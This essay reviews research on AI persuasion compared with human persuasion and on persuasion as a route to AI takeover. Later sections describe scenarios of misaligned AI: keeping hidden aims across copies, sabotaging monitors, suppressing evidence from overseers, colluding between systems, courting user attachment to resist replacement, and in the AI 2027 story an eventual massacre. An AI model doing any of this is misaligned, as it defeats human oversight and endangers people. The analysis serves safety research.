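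In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy, such as raising the state pension age or admitting more immigrants, from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is the average difference in final ratings between participants who talked to that persuader and the control group. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told them to persuade by supplying information, because this had been most effective in earlier work.

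All the human persuaders except the ordinary volunteers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies they expected to argue best. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
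| 87 top performers from an online persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs moved opinion by about 13 points, so someone who would otherwise have finished at 40 might have finished at 53. Among people who opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The most persuasive individual human had an estimated effect 4 points smaller than the AI average.

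Coaching helped less than the researchers expected. The debaters could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then used 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect grew by only about 1 point, which could be chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AIs' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once. In the second, the researchers made some AIs wait about 92 seconds and write about 51 words. These AIs did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

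The AIs seem to have won mainly by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the effect on opinion very closely. Once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. Similarly, Vanguard reports that in two large earlier studies, published in 2025, chatbots were far less persuasive when researchers instructed them not to use facts.

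But long, fast messages may also work because they leave people less time to think of objections. The experiment's rules also slowed the human debaters, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. A campaign with good prepared answers might do better than they did.

False claims accompanied changes of opinion about as strongly as true ones, and participants' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the training and prompting methods that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate. It suggests that a model asked for ever more information may run out of reliable facts. The falsehoods would then be unintended, but a misaligned system could deliberately exploit people's difficulty in spotting them.

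### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation about the charity, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the paper, the AI increased the average donation by about 17 pence and the canvassers increased it by about 6 pence. In the November revision, the AI's effect is more than three times the canvassers'.

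The ratio sounds more impressive than the sums of money involved. It is also uncertain, because the canvassers' effect in June was so small that its margin of error ran from 0 to 13 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers, which is presumably not how they usually raise money. Still, the result shows that the AI's lead extends beyond survey answers.

### How long the effect lasts

The two 2025 studies checked whether opinions stayed changed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which appeared in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. In one of its experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. (David Rand, a senior author of both studies, gave the news agency AFP a rounder figure of about half.)

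The other study, in *Nature*, concerned elections. More than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, supporters of the opposing candidate moved toward the chatbot's candidate by roughly two to four points out of 100. In Canada and Poland, the shift was up to 10 points. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so a warning doesn't prevent persuasion altogether. About a third of the effect persisted after a month, according to Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

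Hackenburg and colleagues waited longer to follow up, inviting their participants back in September 2026, between about five and ten months after most of the conversations. The AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The team hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, and people who return to a survey may differ from those who don't, but a 14-minute chat doesn't lastingly change the average person's mind.

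An adviser could keep persuading the same person, though. Suppose it moves a minister by one point a day on some question, and 40% of any shift survives for a month. She would lose about 3% of the accumulated shift each day, so the shift would level off at about 33 points, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. If the conversations stopped, the shift would shrink to about 13 points after a month.

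This assumes that the thirtieth conversation works as well as the first. It may not, because the adviser will run out of new arguments and the minister may get bored. But the effect also seems to fade more slowly over time. A steady loss of 60% a month would leave only 1% of the effect after five months, whereas the follow-up found about 15% left after five to ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as something researchers still need to test.

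### Forethought's lower estimate

Researchers at Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, give a much less dramatic assessment in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). Their definition of persuasion covers nearly every kind of deliberate social influence, including selling, negotiating, making friends, holding attention, deceiving people and inventing ideologies. These activities are much closer than a chat about pensions to what an adviser in a ministry would have to do.

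The scale has four levels, from lowest to highest: the median person; the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales; the best humans, such as Henry Kissinger in diplomacy; and anything meaningfully better than the best humans in several important ways. Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional.

The experiments alone would support a higher estimate, but Linch considers them contrived. Each one tests a single short conversation, and the donations were fractions of a pound. AI persuasion also seems to have much less reach and effect in the world than one would expect if the models were as persuasive as professionals. Linch is moderately uncertain, but gives this general impression more weight than the experiments. Tadepalli, who looked for effects in the 2026 midterm elections, came to a similar view.

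The estimate and the experiments are compatible. An AI system can be very persuasive in experiments and still have little impact in the world, partly because most AI persuaders lack an audience. But that low impact is weaker evidence about how much influence an AI adviser to a ministry could have, because the adviser already has an audience.

Linch also gives a reason to think experiments understate the models' ability. OpenAI asked contractors to compare GPT-4o's arguments with those people had written on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users invite others to change their minds. The model ranked at about the 78th percentile. Researchers in Zurich then ran AI accounts on the forum without telling its users, and these accounts reached the 98th percentile at actually changing minds. They lied freely, posing as a rape victim in one case and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter in another.

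Linch condemns the ethics of the Zurich experiment but thinks the ethical violations made it more realistic, because an AI trying to gain power wouldn't follow a university's rules either. The two percentiles measure different things. One is based on contractors' ratings of the quality of the arguments, and the other on forum users' reports of whether they had changed their minds. People who post on that forum have also volunteered to be persuaded.

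Any estimate of how persuasive AI systems are will date quickly. A review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, and less than a year later AIs were beating human champions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, whereas earlier research had found that AI did not. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

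### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

People who doubt that superhuman persuasion is possible think there is less room to improve on human persuasion than we tend to assume. In that respect, they see persuasion as more like noughts and crosses, which nobody can play much better than a bright ten-year-old, and less like chess, which rewards skill far beyond the human level. They don't think this is because persuasion is simple, as noughts and crosses is.

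They point out that humans have always persuaded one another and resisted persuasion. Both abilities mattered a lot to our ancestors, so evolution may already have produced most of the techniques that work and most of the defences against them.

It is also hard to tell which strategies work in social life. A chess program learns within an hour whether its strategy won, but a politician may wait years to learn whether a speech mattered and never find out for sure. Famous politicians usually rise once, in one country, when conditions suit them. Among salespeople, much of the difference in results seems to come from finding the right customers and trying often. If luck and circumstances decide most outcomes, a cleverer persuader can't improve them much.

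The argument from evolution is the weaker of these. Evolution also spent millions of years on running, but cars are still faster because their designers didn't have to use muscle. Human persuaders are limited by having one mouth, typing slowly and remembering imperfectly. The AIs in Hackenburg and colleagues' study gained their lead because they didn't have these limits.

The AIs lost their lead when the researchers imposed human limits on them again. A sceptic could take this to mean that the best humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive a given number of words can be. It could also mean that these six models used only techniques that humans already use. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the researchers told every model to use the same strategy.

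It does suggest that more text won't make a persuader much more effective in a single conversation. Roughly tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If each further tripling added the same amount, another 12 points would require three more triplings, or about 1,000 claims in 14 minutes, which is faster than people can read. Six replies of the AIs' average length already total almost 1,800 words, which would take an ordinary reader more than half of the conversation to read.

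People who think AI could become much more persuasive therefore point to advantages other than the volume of text. An AI is patient, can talk to millions of people at once, and can adapt to each reply. The *Science* study found that a conversation was more persuasive than a written message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5.

Knowing a person well should also help an AI persuade them, but there is less evidence for this. The UK AI Security Institute found that personalisation mattered less than how developers trained and prompted a model. However, an AI that had handled someone's letters for six years would know that person far better than one given a few facts about a stranger. Lyndon Johnson was famously effective at persuading his colleagues in the US Senate, where he knew what each of them wanted and feared, but much less effective at persuading the public over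 Vietnam. His career suggests that someone may be extraordinarily persuasive with people they know well, even if they are not with the public.

Training a language model by rewarding it whenever it persuades someone could increase its persuasiveness the most. Language models mostly learn about people from what people have written, and get little practice in changing what a particular person does.

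Scale would then solve part of the problem of noise. Suppose people's answers vary with a standard deviation of σ = 20 points, and a new way of arguing is better than the old one by δ = 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual standard of evidence, an experimenter needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 6,300

conversations with each version. A canvasser who held ten conversations per working day would need about five years to make this one comparison. A chat service with a million suitable conversations a day could make about 80 such comparisons daily, and small improvements might add up.

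The developer would still need to know which conversations had succeeded. Users sometimes write "you've convinced me", but a model rewarded for that sentence might learn to get people to say it out of politeness instead of changing their minds. The model could practise on other AIs that imitate people, but it would then learn whatever works on the imitations, which may not work on people. Paying real people to practise with the model would be slow and expensive.

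Training an AI to persuade leaders would be even harder. The world has about 200 heads of government, who differ enormously from one another, and the results of advising one may take years to appear. An AI could practice on the public, but that wouldn't give it thousands of trials on presidents. Training on outcomes could plausibly produce a much better canvasser than any human, but it's less clear that it would produce an irresistible adviser to a head of state.

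People might also learn to dismiss anything an AI tells them. So far, however, labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't made it less persuasive.

### What a less persuasive system would need instead

A takeover by persuasion may not require superhuman persuasion. But a less persuasive system would have to rely more on its other abilities or on the people around it.

An irresistibly persuasive AI might need only one meeting. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an adviser that succeeds by being useful, which has to keep a hidden aim for years. This is harder for an AI than for a human conspirator, who can remember the plan from day to day. Many AI systems begin each conversation with only the notes and files their users give them. The system would have to either write its plan down, where somebody might find it, or work out the same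 plan each time from its goals and the situation. After its developer retrained it on new data, its successor would have to do the same.

Copies of the system create a similar problem. If the energy minister and the finance minister each ask their own copy why the manual control rooms should close, the answers need to agree. Suppose each copy gives the agreed story 98% of the time. If twenty ministers each ask once, the chance that they all hear it is about two in three. If each asks ten times, the chance that every answer matches it falls below 2%. A mismatch might pass for an ordinary mistake, though, and a true but selective story is much easier to keep consistent than an invented one. Copies that reason alike may also agree without exchanging messages.

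If officials defer to AI on most things, even a fairly ordinary system could have great influence. It wouldn't need to give brilliant advice, or to plan much before it began exploiting their deference. This scenario requires the least capable AI but depends the most on human behavior, since officials in many institutions would have to stop checking AI advice at the same time.

| Level of ability | What the system must do | Planning and copies | What researchers have shown |
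|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman persuasion | Win over resistant leaders in real conditions, even against their own interests, much more reliably than the best human could | Little planning if a few meetings are enough; one copy might do | Hackenburg and colleagues found AIs 4 to 6 points ahead of debaters and canvassers in short text chats. Nobody has shown an AI that can reliably win over people determined to resist |
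| Expert-level advice with earned trust | Be more useful than human staff for years, hide its goals, and mislead the leader when it matters | A stable aim that survives updates and replacement; copies whose accounts agree | Models can supply information faster and more persuasively than experts. The experiments lasted minutes, so they don't show whether a model could keep a hidden aim through years of advice |
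| Ordinary competence with widespread deference | Do routine work well enough that officials stop checking it, then steer some of the results | Almost none for the deference itself, some to exploit it; copies with the same bias push the same way without coordinating | Anthropic found some consumers handing their judgement to Claude, with severe cases rare. Its data don't show how often officials do this |

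The experiments bear mostly on the first level, where the gap between the evidence and what a takeover would need is widest.

### What developers and regulators watch for

AI companies publish frameworks that name the dangerous abilities they test for. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. It said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

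That top level described superhuman persuasion well, but an adviser could reach it only by asking the people it advised to do things that would hurt them. The energy minister's adviser mostly recommends things that help her, and those recommendations would not count toward that level.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm. The threshold covers misuse by people. Nobody is misusing the minister's adviser, so that case would come under a separate part of the framework, on models that might undermine human control.

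The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to addressing the problem of persuading leaders. It lists harmful manipulation and loss of human control among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess, and its definition of manipulation covers attempts to influence high-stakes decision-makers as well as large populations. Signing is voluntary, but OpenAI signed and so agreed to assess manipulation after dropping persuasion from its own framework. Because the code lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable, a company could test a model only on volunteers and still claim to have assessed the risk to leaders.

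Whether a model will try to persuade is separate from how well it can. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, without any tricks to get around its safeguards, even though Google DeepMind had adopted its manipulation threshold five months earlier. Such refusals protect people from users with obviously terrible aims, but they would do little to protect a minister whose AI adviser recommended an unremarkable, defensible law about the electricity grid.

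## Whether people in power can be moved as study participants are

Almost all participants in experiments on AI persuasion have been paid members of the public, with little at stake and nobody to consult. An energy minister has staff to consult, a career that depends on her decisions, and settled opinions on the subjects she knows best. These might make her harder to persuade, but there is little direct evidence of how much harder.

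One reason is that there are so few leaders to study. Suppose all 200 or so heads of government joined an experiment, and half of them talked to an AI. If their answers varied as much as in the earlier calculation (σ = 20), the smallest effect that researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting is

(1.96 + 0.84) × 20 × √(2 ÷ 100) ≈ 7.9 points.

They would probably detect an effect as large as the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured among the public. They would miss a 4-point effect about seven times in ten, though 4 points could still decide a close question.

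Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, asked eight researchers how much a misaligned AI would raise the chance of a decision that weakens human control of AI. The answers averaged 20 to 30 percentage points but varied widely.

### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

The nearest evidence comes from professionals. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 employees of the consulting firm BCG, who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged all 4,339 prompts and looked at what happened when a consultant questioned the model's answer. (Harvard Business Review (2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, perhaps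 because it includes people who never questioned the model.)

GPT-4 usually defended its answer, first by producing more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered him and promised to be thorough, but kept its conclusion. If he still wasn't satisfied, it mixed these tactics with claims about its own credibility and described the analysis as something "we" were doing.

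Walsh doesn't say how many consultants gave in. The best clue comes from a larger experiment at BCG that used the same task. Its designers chose a case with a right answer that GPT-4 tended to miss, and consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find that answer than those who worked without it. The consultants had something at stake, because taking part counted towards their annual bonus and the committee that reviewed their careers heard who had done best. But some of those who used GPT-4 accepted its first answer without arguing, so part of the 19-point gap came from deference, and the figures don't show how much came from persuasion.

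The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may have no correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend their own approach against a professor. The objection about the task applies less to the larger experiment, whose designers had a particular answer in mind. The objection about the model's age is stronger, because GPT-4 is several generations old and a newer model might concede too easily or argue much better.

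The study suggests that cross-examining an AI adviser is a poor way to check its advice. A minister who does so gives the adviser another chance to persuade her. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the conversation. The minister could, for example, take the figures to a grid engineer.

### Cadets who identified aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, sometimes wrong, that the researchers attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

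In the rounds where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials in those rounds, including the ones in which the AI was right. For only the trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

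Military training may explain the difference, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of answers right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, which is little better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues still found the difference after adjusting for this. But they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people learned a lot about AI in between. The study also tested cadets rather than generals, and it gave them a guide to wing shapes, while generals have no such guide for their hardest decisions.

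Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in training. That is sensible but less reassuring, because a misaligned adviser with an excellent six-year record would look like the well-tested one. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

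Both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Experienced crews can also reject good advice. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

### What expertise protects

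Studies of other professions show a similar pattern. Earlier research summarised in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts tend to discount even superior advice, while novices follow poor advice too readily. Experienced radiologists, for instance, are more likely to ignore a correct AI reading, especially if it contradicts their first diagnosis. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people who had never tutored. The novices trusted the AI more and made more mistakes when it was wrong, but were more accurate overall.

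Experts therefore lose accuracy by resisting advice. Someone who is right 80% of the time will usually do worse by overruling an adviser that is right 90% of the time, unless she can tell which cases the adviser got wrong. A leader who noticed this might reasonably decide to overrule her adviser less often.

Leaders are also experts in only a small part of their work. The minister may be an expert at winning votes and running a department, but she is a novice in grid stability and most other subjects she signs papers on. If the pattern holds for politicians, she would resist the adviser's opinions about her party but accept its opinions about the manual control rooms, which are the ones a misaligned adviser would mainly need her to accept.

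### Judges and mayors

People in high office also have ordinary biases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and automated risk assessment, cites several studies of anchoring, in which even an irrelevant number pulls someone's estimate towards it. In one, Englich and colleagues (2006) asked German legal professionals to roll loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a nine gave her about eight months on average, compared with about five for those who rolled a three. An adviser who proposes the first figure in a negotiation or a budget could presumably influence an official at least as much.

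Advice can also lose its influence. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed their decisions considerably at first, then gradually returned to their old habits. This simple score couldn't argue or learn what each judge cared about, so a modern AI adviser might keep its influence longer. Still, a return to old habits is what sceptics expect of people who have settled views and are free to ignore advice.

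The strongest evidence that advice can move elected leaders comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors had staff and something to lose, and the researchers measured what the municipal governments did rather than what the mayors said in a questionnaire.

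However, the information was true, the letters were cheap, and the mayors presumably wanted the money. The experiment therefore shows that leaders act on useful advice, which is what a trusted AI adviser would offer first, but not that they would follow advice to give up power.

### AI advice in government

AI systems already have some access to people in power, though many of the best-known examples are announcements. In January 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced Grok's arrival on the Pentagon's network and promised "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network". He also planned to make all appropriate military data available to AI, according to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. Hegseth was describing what military staff will be able to use, and he didn't specify whose decisions would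 change.

In June 2025, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a more formal role for AI. He said that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would analyse decisions as ministers considered them, give technical advice, and advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Few human advisers have regular access to every minister at once. But ministers can ignore the system, and the plan is not evidence that they listen to it.

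The evidence of use in war is better. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US commanders relied heavily on the Maven Smart System, which combines military data and helps identify targets, in the war against Iran. It reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. In earlier work, a team of twenty using Maven matched a targeting unit of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Such speed leaves less time for checking, but identifying a target is very different from advising on whether to fight.

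Some heads of government use chatbots themselves. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often consulted AI for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes his typical questions: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Kristersson said other members of his cabinet used AI too. *Sweden's prime minister uses ChatGPT. How else are governments using chatbots?* (Min, 2025) reports that his remarks provoked a backlash. His spokesperson replied that he didn't share sensitive information, according to UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT*. Asking for the opposite view is a good habit, and a second opinion may not change what he decides.

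AI use is also widespread further down the hierarchy. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public-sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*. Of these, 68% had used generative AI at work, including 77% of supervisors and 62% of other staff. In the EU countries, 65% had used it but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI, so many workers had started without a decision from above. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read or edit documents.

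The respondents came from an online panel of paid survey-takers, who probably use AI more than most people. More than half worked in education or health, so a supervisor in the sample was more likely to run part of a school or hospital than part of a ministry.

Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a program to recognise AI-written political text and applied it to written statements in the British parliament and members' motions in Sweden. In 2026, the program flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of the British texts. It had flagged 2.4% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so those must have been false alarms. In Sweden, the share rose from 1.0% to 9.4% over a similar period. The program flagged fewer texts when it classified each one as a whole, about 2% in Britain and 6% in Sweden.

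None of the texts disclosed AI use. However, the program can't show whether the politician or an aide used AI, or whether the AI supplied the policy or only the wording.

Even advice that people like may not change what they do. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. The participants considered the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations were no different. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI did increase donations, but it was trying to raise money. A leader's praise for her chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it influences her. A record of what she intended before she consulted it and what she did afterwards would be better evidence.

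### Reaching leaders through other people

An AI that couldn't persuade a leader might persuade the people she depends on, such as junior staff, voters and customers. They resemble study participants much more than she does, so the studies are better evidence about this indirect route than about persuading her directly.

Suppose a minister's civil servants have five plans for preventing blackouts and will send her the best three. They ask an AI to compare the five, and it gives low marks to the two that keep engineers in charge. The minister chooses freely among the remaining three, which all automate the grid. Her experience and her distrust of AI don't help her, because she never sees the other two. An official who knew the grid well might put one of them back on the list, but a new recruit with a deadline probably wouldn't.

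Avoiding AI is also difficult for a politician with a staff. Rushing mentions Rob Ashton, a candidate for leader of Canada's New Democratic Party who campaigned against AI replacing workers. Someone, possibly his staff, used ChatGPT to answer voters' questions on Reddit in his name.

Politicians also pay attention to messages from constituents, and an AI can write such messages. For a 2023 paper, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 American state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the rest. The legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about 2 percentage points less often. That result is now dated, since today's models write much better and legislators have more reason to be suspicious.

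Legislators vote differently when they learn what their constituents think. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson (2011) gave randomly chosen New Mexico legislators the results of an opinion poll in their districts, and those legislators were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. The poll was genuine, but an AI that could convincingly fake public opinion, or change it, might have a similar effect. It would have to do so in many districts to win a vote, because authority in a legislature is divided among its members.

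Users' attachment to an AI model has already changed a company's decision about it. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o was trying to save itself, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its customers happy.

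A misaligned system could benefit from the same kind of attachment, because loyal users might delay its replacement. GPT-4o's users delayed its removal from ChatGPT by about six months. OpenAI removed the model again in February 2026, when it said only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

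## How persuasion compares with force as a route to takeover

GPT-4o's users kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. A delay like that would help a misaligned system only if it could use the time, and some writers expect it would spend that time preparing to use force. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, a post about AI systems that can shape people's beliefs but can't yet seize infrastructure safely, warns of strategies to "build a memetic/political cocoon first, pursue physical power later". The cocoon is a large body of people who would object to switching the system off. On this view, persuasion protects the system until it is strong enough to make its control permanent by force.

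Others think the system might skip one of these stages, since it might not need anyone's support if it had enough weapons, or weapons if it had enough support.

### Defeating humanity by force

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems could take over by force. He defines "defeat" as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, and explicitly leaves out subtle manipulation. He sets aside why AI systems would want to do this, and assumes that they do and that they cooperate with one another against people.

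His argument doesn't need a superhuman system. He supposes that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Whoever trained it could then use the same amount of computing to run it for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one, and would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, so there might soon be billions of them.

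Because people could switch off the computers, Karnofsky thinks the copies would need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and make weapons without interference. They might recruit human allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them well after the AIs had won. An ally could rent a building and some servers in his own name, and the authorities would see only a person running a legal business. The copies might also fake evidence that a company's computers were doing the company's work, or make a deal with a government. From their headquarters they could develop biological weapons, or help manufacture robots with hidden back doors. By the time the threat was clear, attacking the headquarters might be about as unappealing as attacking a small, well-armed country.

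Even this plan requires the AIs to persuade people, but those people can be much less important, such as a landlord or a financial trader, and nobody has to pass a law. The AIs' human proxies might still talk, and one who went to the police early enough could stop the plan.

Governments and companies would also have their own AI systems, which might defend them. Karnofsky thinks this balance of power is a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about AI, but not to his, because he assumes the AIs side with each other. Much of his conclusion depends on that assumption. If half the copies stayed loyal to people, the other half would face opponents with the same skills and, at least at first, far more factories and soldiers.

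### Persuasion first, then force, in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a takeover that begins in committee meetings and ends with biological weapons. It is a forecast written as a story with two endings, and its authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises to prepare it. They consider it one of many possible futures. They have since explained that they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

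OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has a system called Agent-4 and a two-month lead over its Chinese rival. Its researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. For example, when they add random noise to its internal workings, it gets better at some safety research, as if it had been spending effort on sabotage. A whistleblower tells the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee to run the company jointly with its management. The "race" ending starts when the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

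AI persuasion plays little visible part in that vote, which is the story's most important decision and comes before its most persuasive system exists. Human executives argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that stopping would give up America's lead. Agent-4 would have lost if two members had voted the other way.

Agent-4 then designs that system, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 can read the company's internal messages and email, and it predicts very accurately what evidence would alarm or reassure the committee. It suppresses the alarming evidence and produces plenty of reassuring evidence. It also shows the members impressive prototypes of what it could do with more freedom. In November 2027, the committee gives it more autonomy over power plants and data centres, new products, lobbying and military research, including cyberattacks on China. The committee keeps the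 monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it and is sabotaging it.

By December, cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do for hours a day. It slants its advice slightly and arranges favours between politicians. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still switch it off, so it keeps working through politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future.

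Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions in 2028, and officials nearly always grant it. It convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, and they overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. The Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing, because the two systems have secretly agreed to help each other. Both countries build zones full of automated factories, which by the end of the year are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the two governments agree to stop the arms race and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which inherits the goals of the two misaligned systems.

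Consensus-1 starts killing people only in mid-2030, soon after it obtains permission to build in areas where they live. It builds around them for about three months, then finds them too much of an obstacle and releases a dozen biological weapons. Most people die within hours after it triggers the weapons, and drones kill nearly all the rest.

On this timeline, the violence comes about two and a half years after people lost control. The story gives no exact date when the system stops needing consent, but it must fall between December 2027, when officials could still shut it down, and late 2029, when everyone knows the AIs would win a fight and leaders are only pretending to lead. The change comes as robots and automated weapons replace people whose refusal would have mattered. Consensus-1 keeps asking for permission long after a refusal could no longer stop it.

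If the decisive step came in late 2027, this was mainly a takeover by persuasion, although it ended in mass murder. But Agent-5 also relied on sabotage and may have blackmailed one or two officials. The sabotage mattered at least as much as the advice, because the committee might have discovered what Agent-5 was doing and stopped it if the monitoring had worked.

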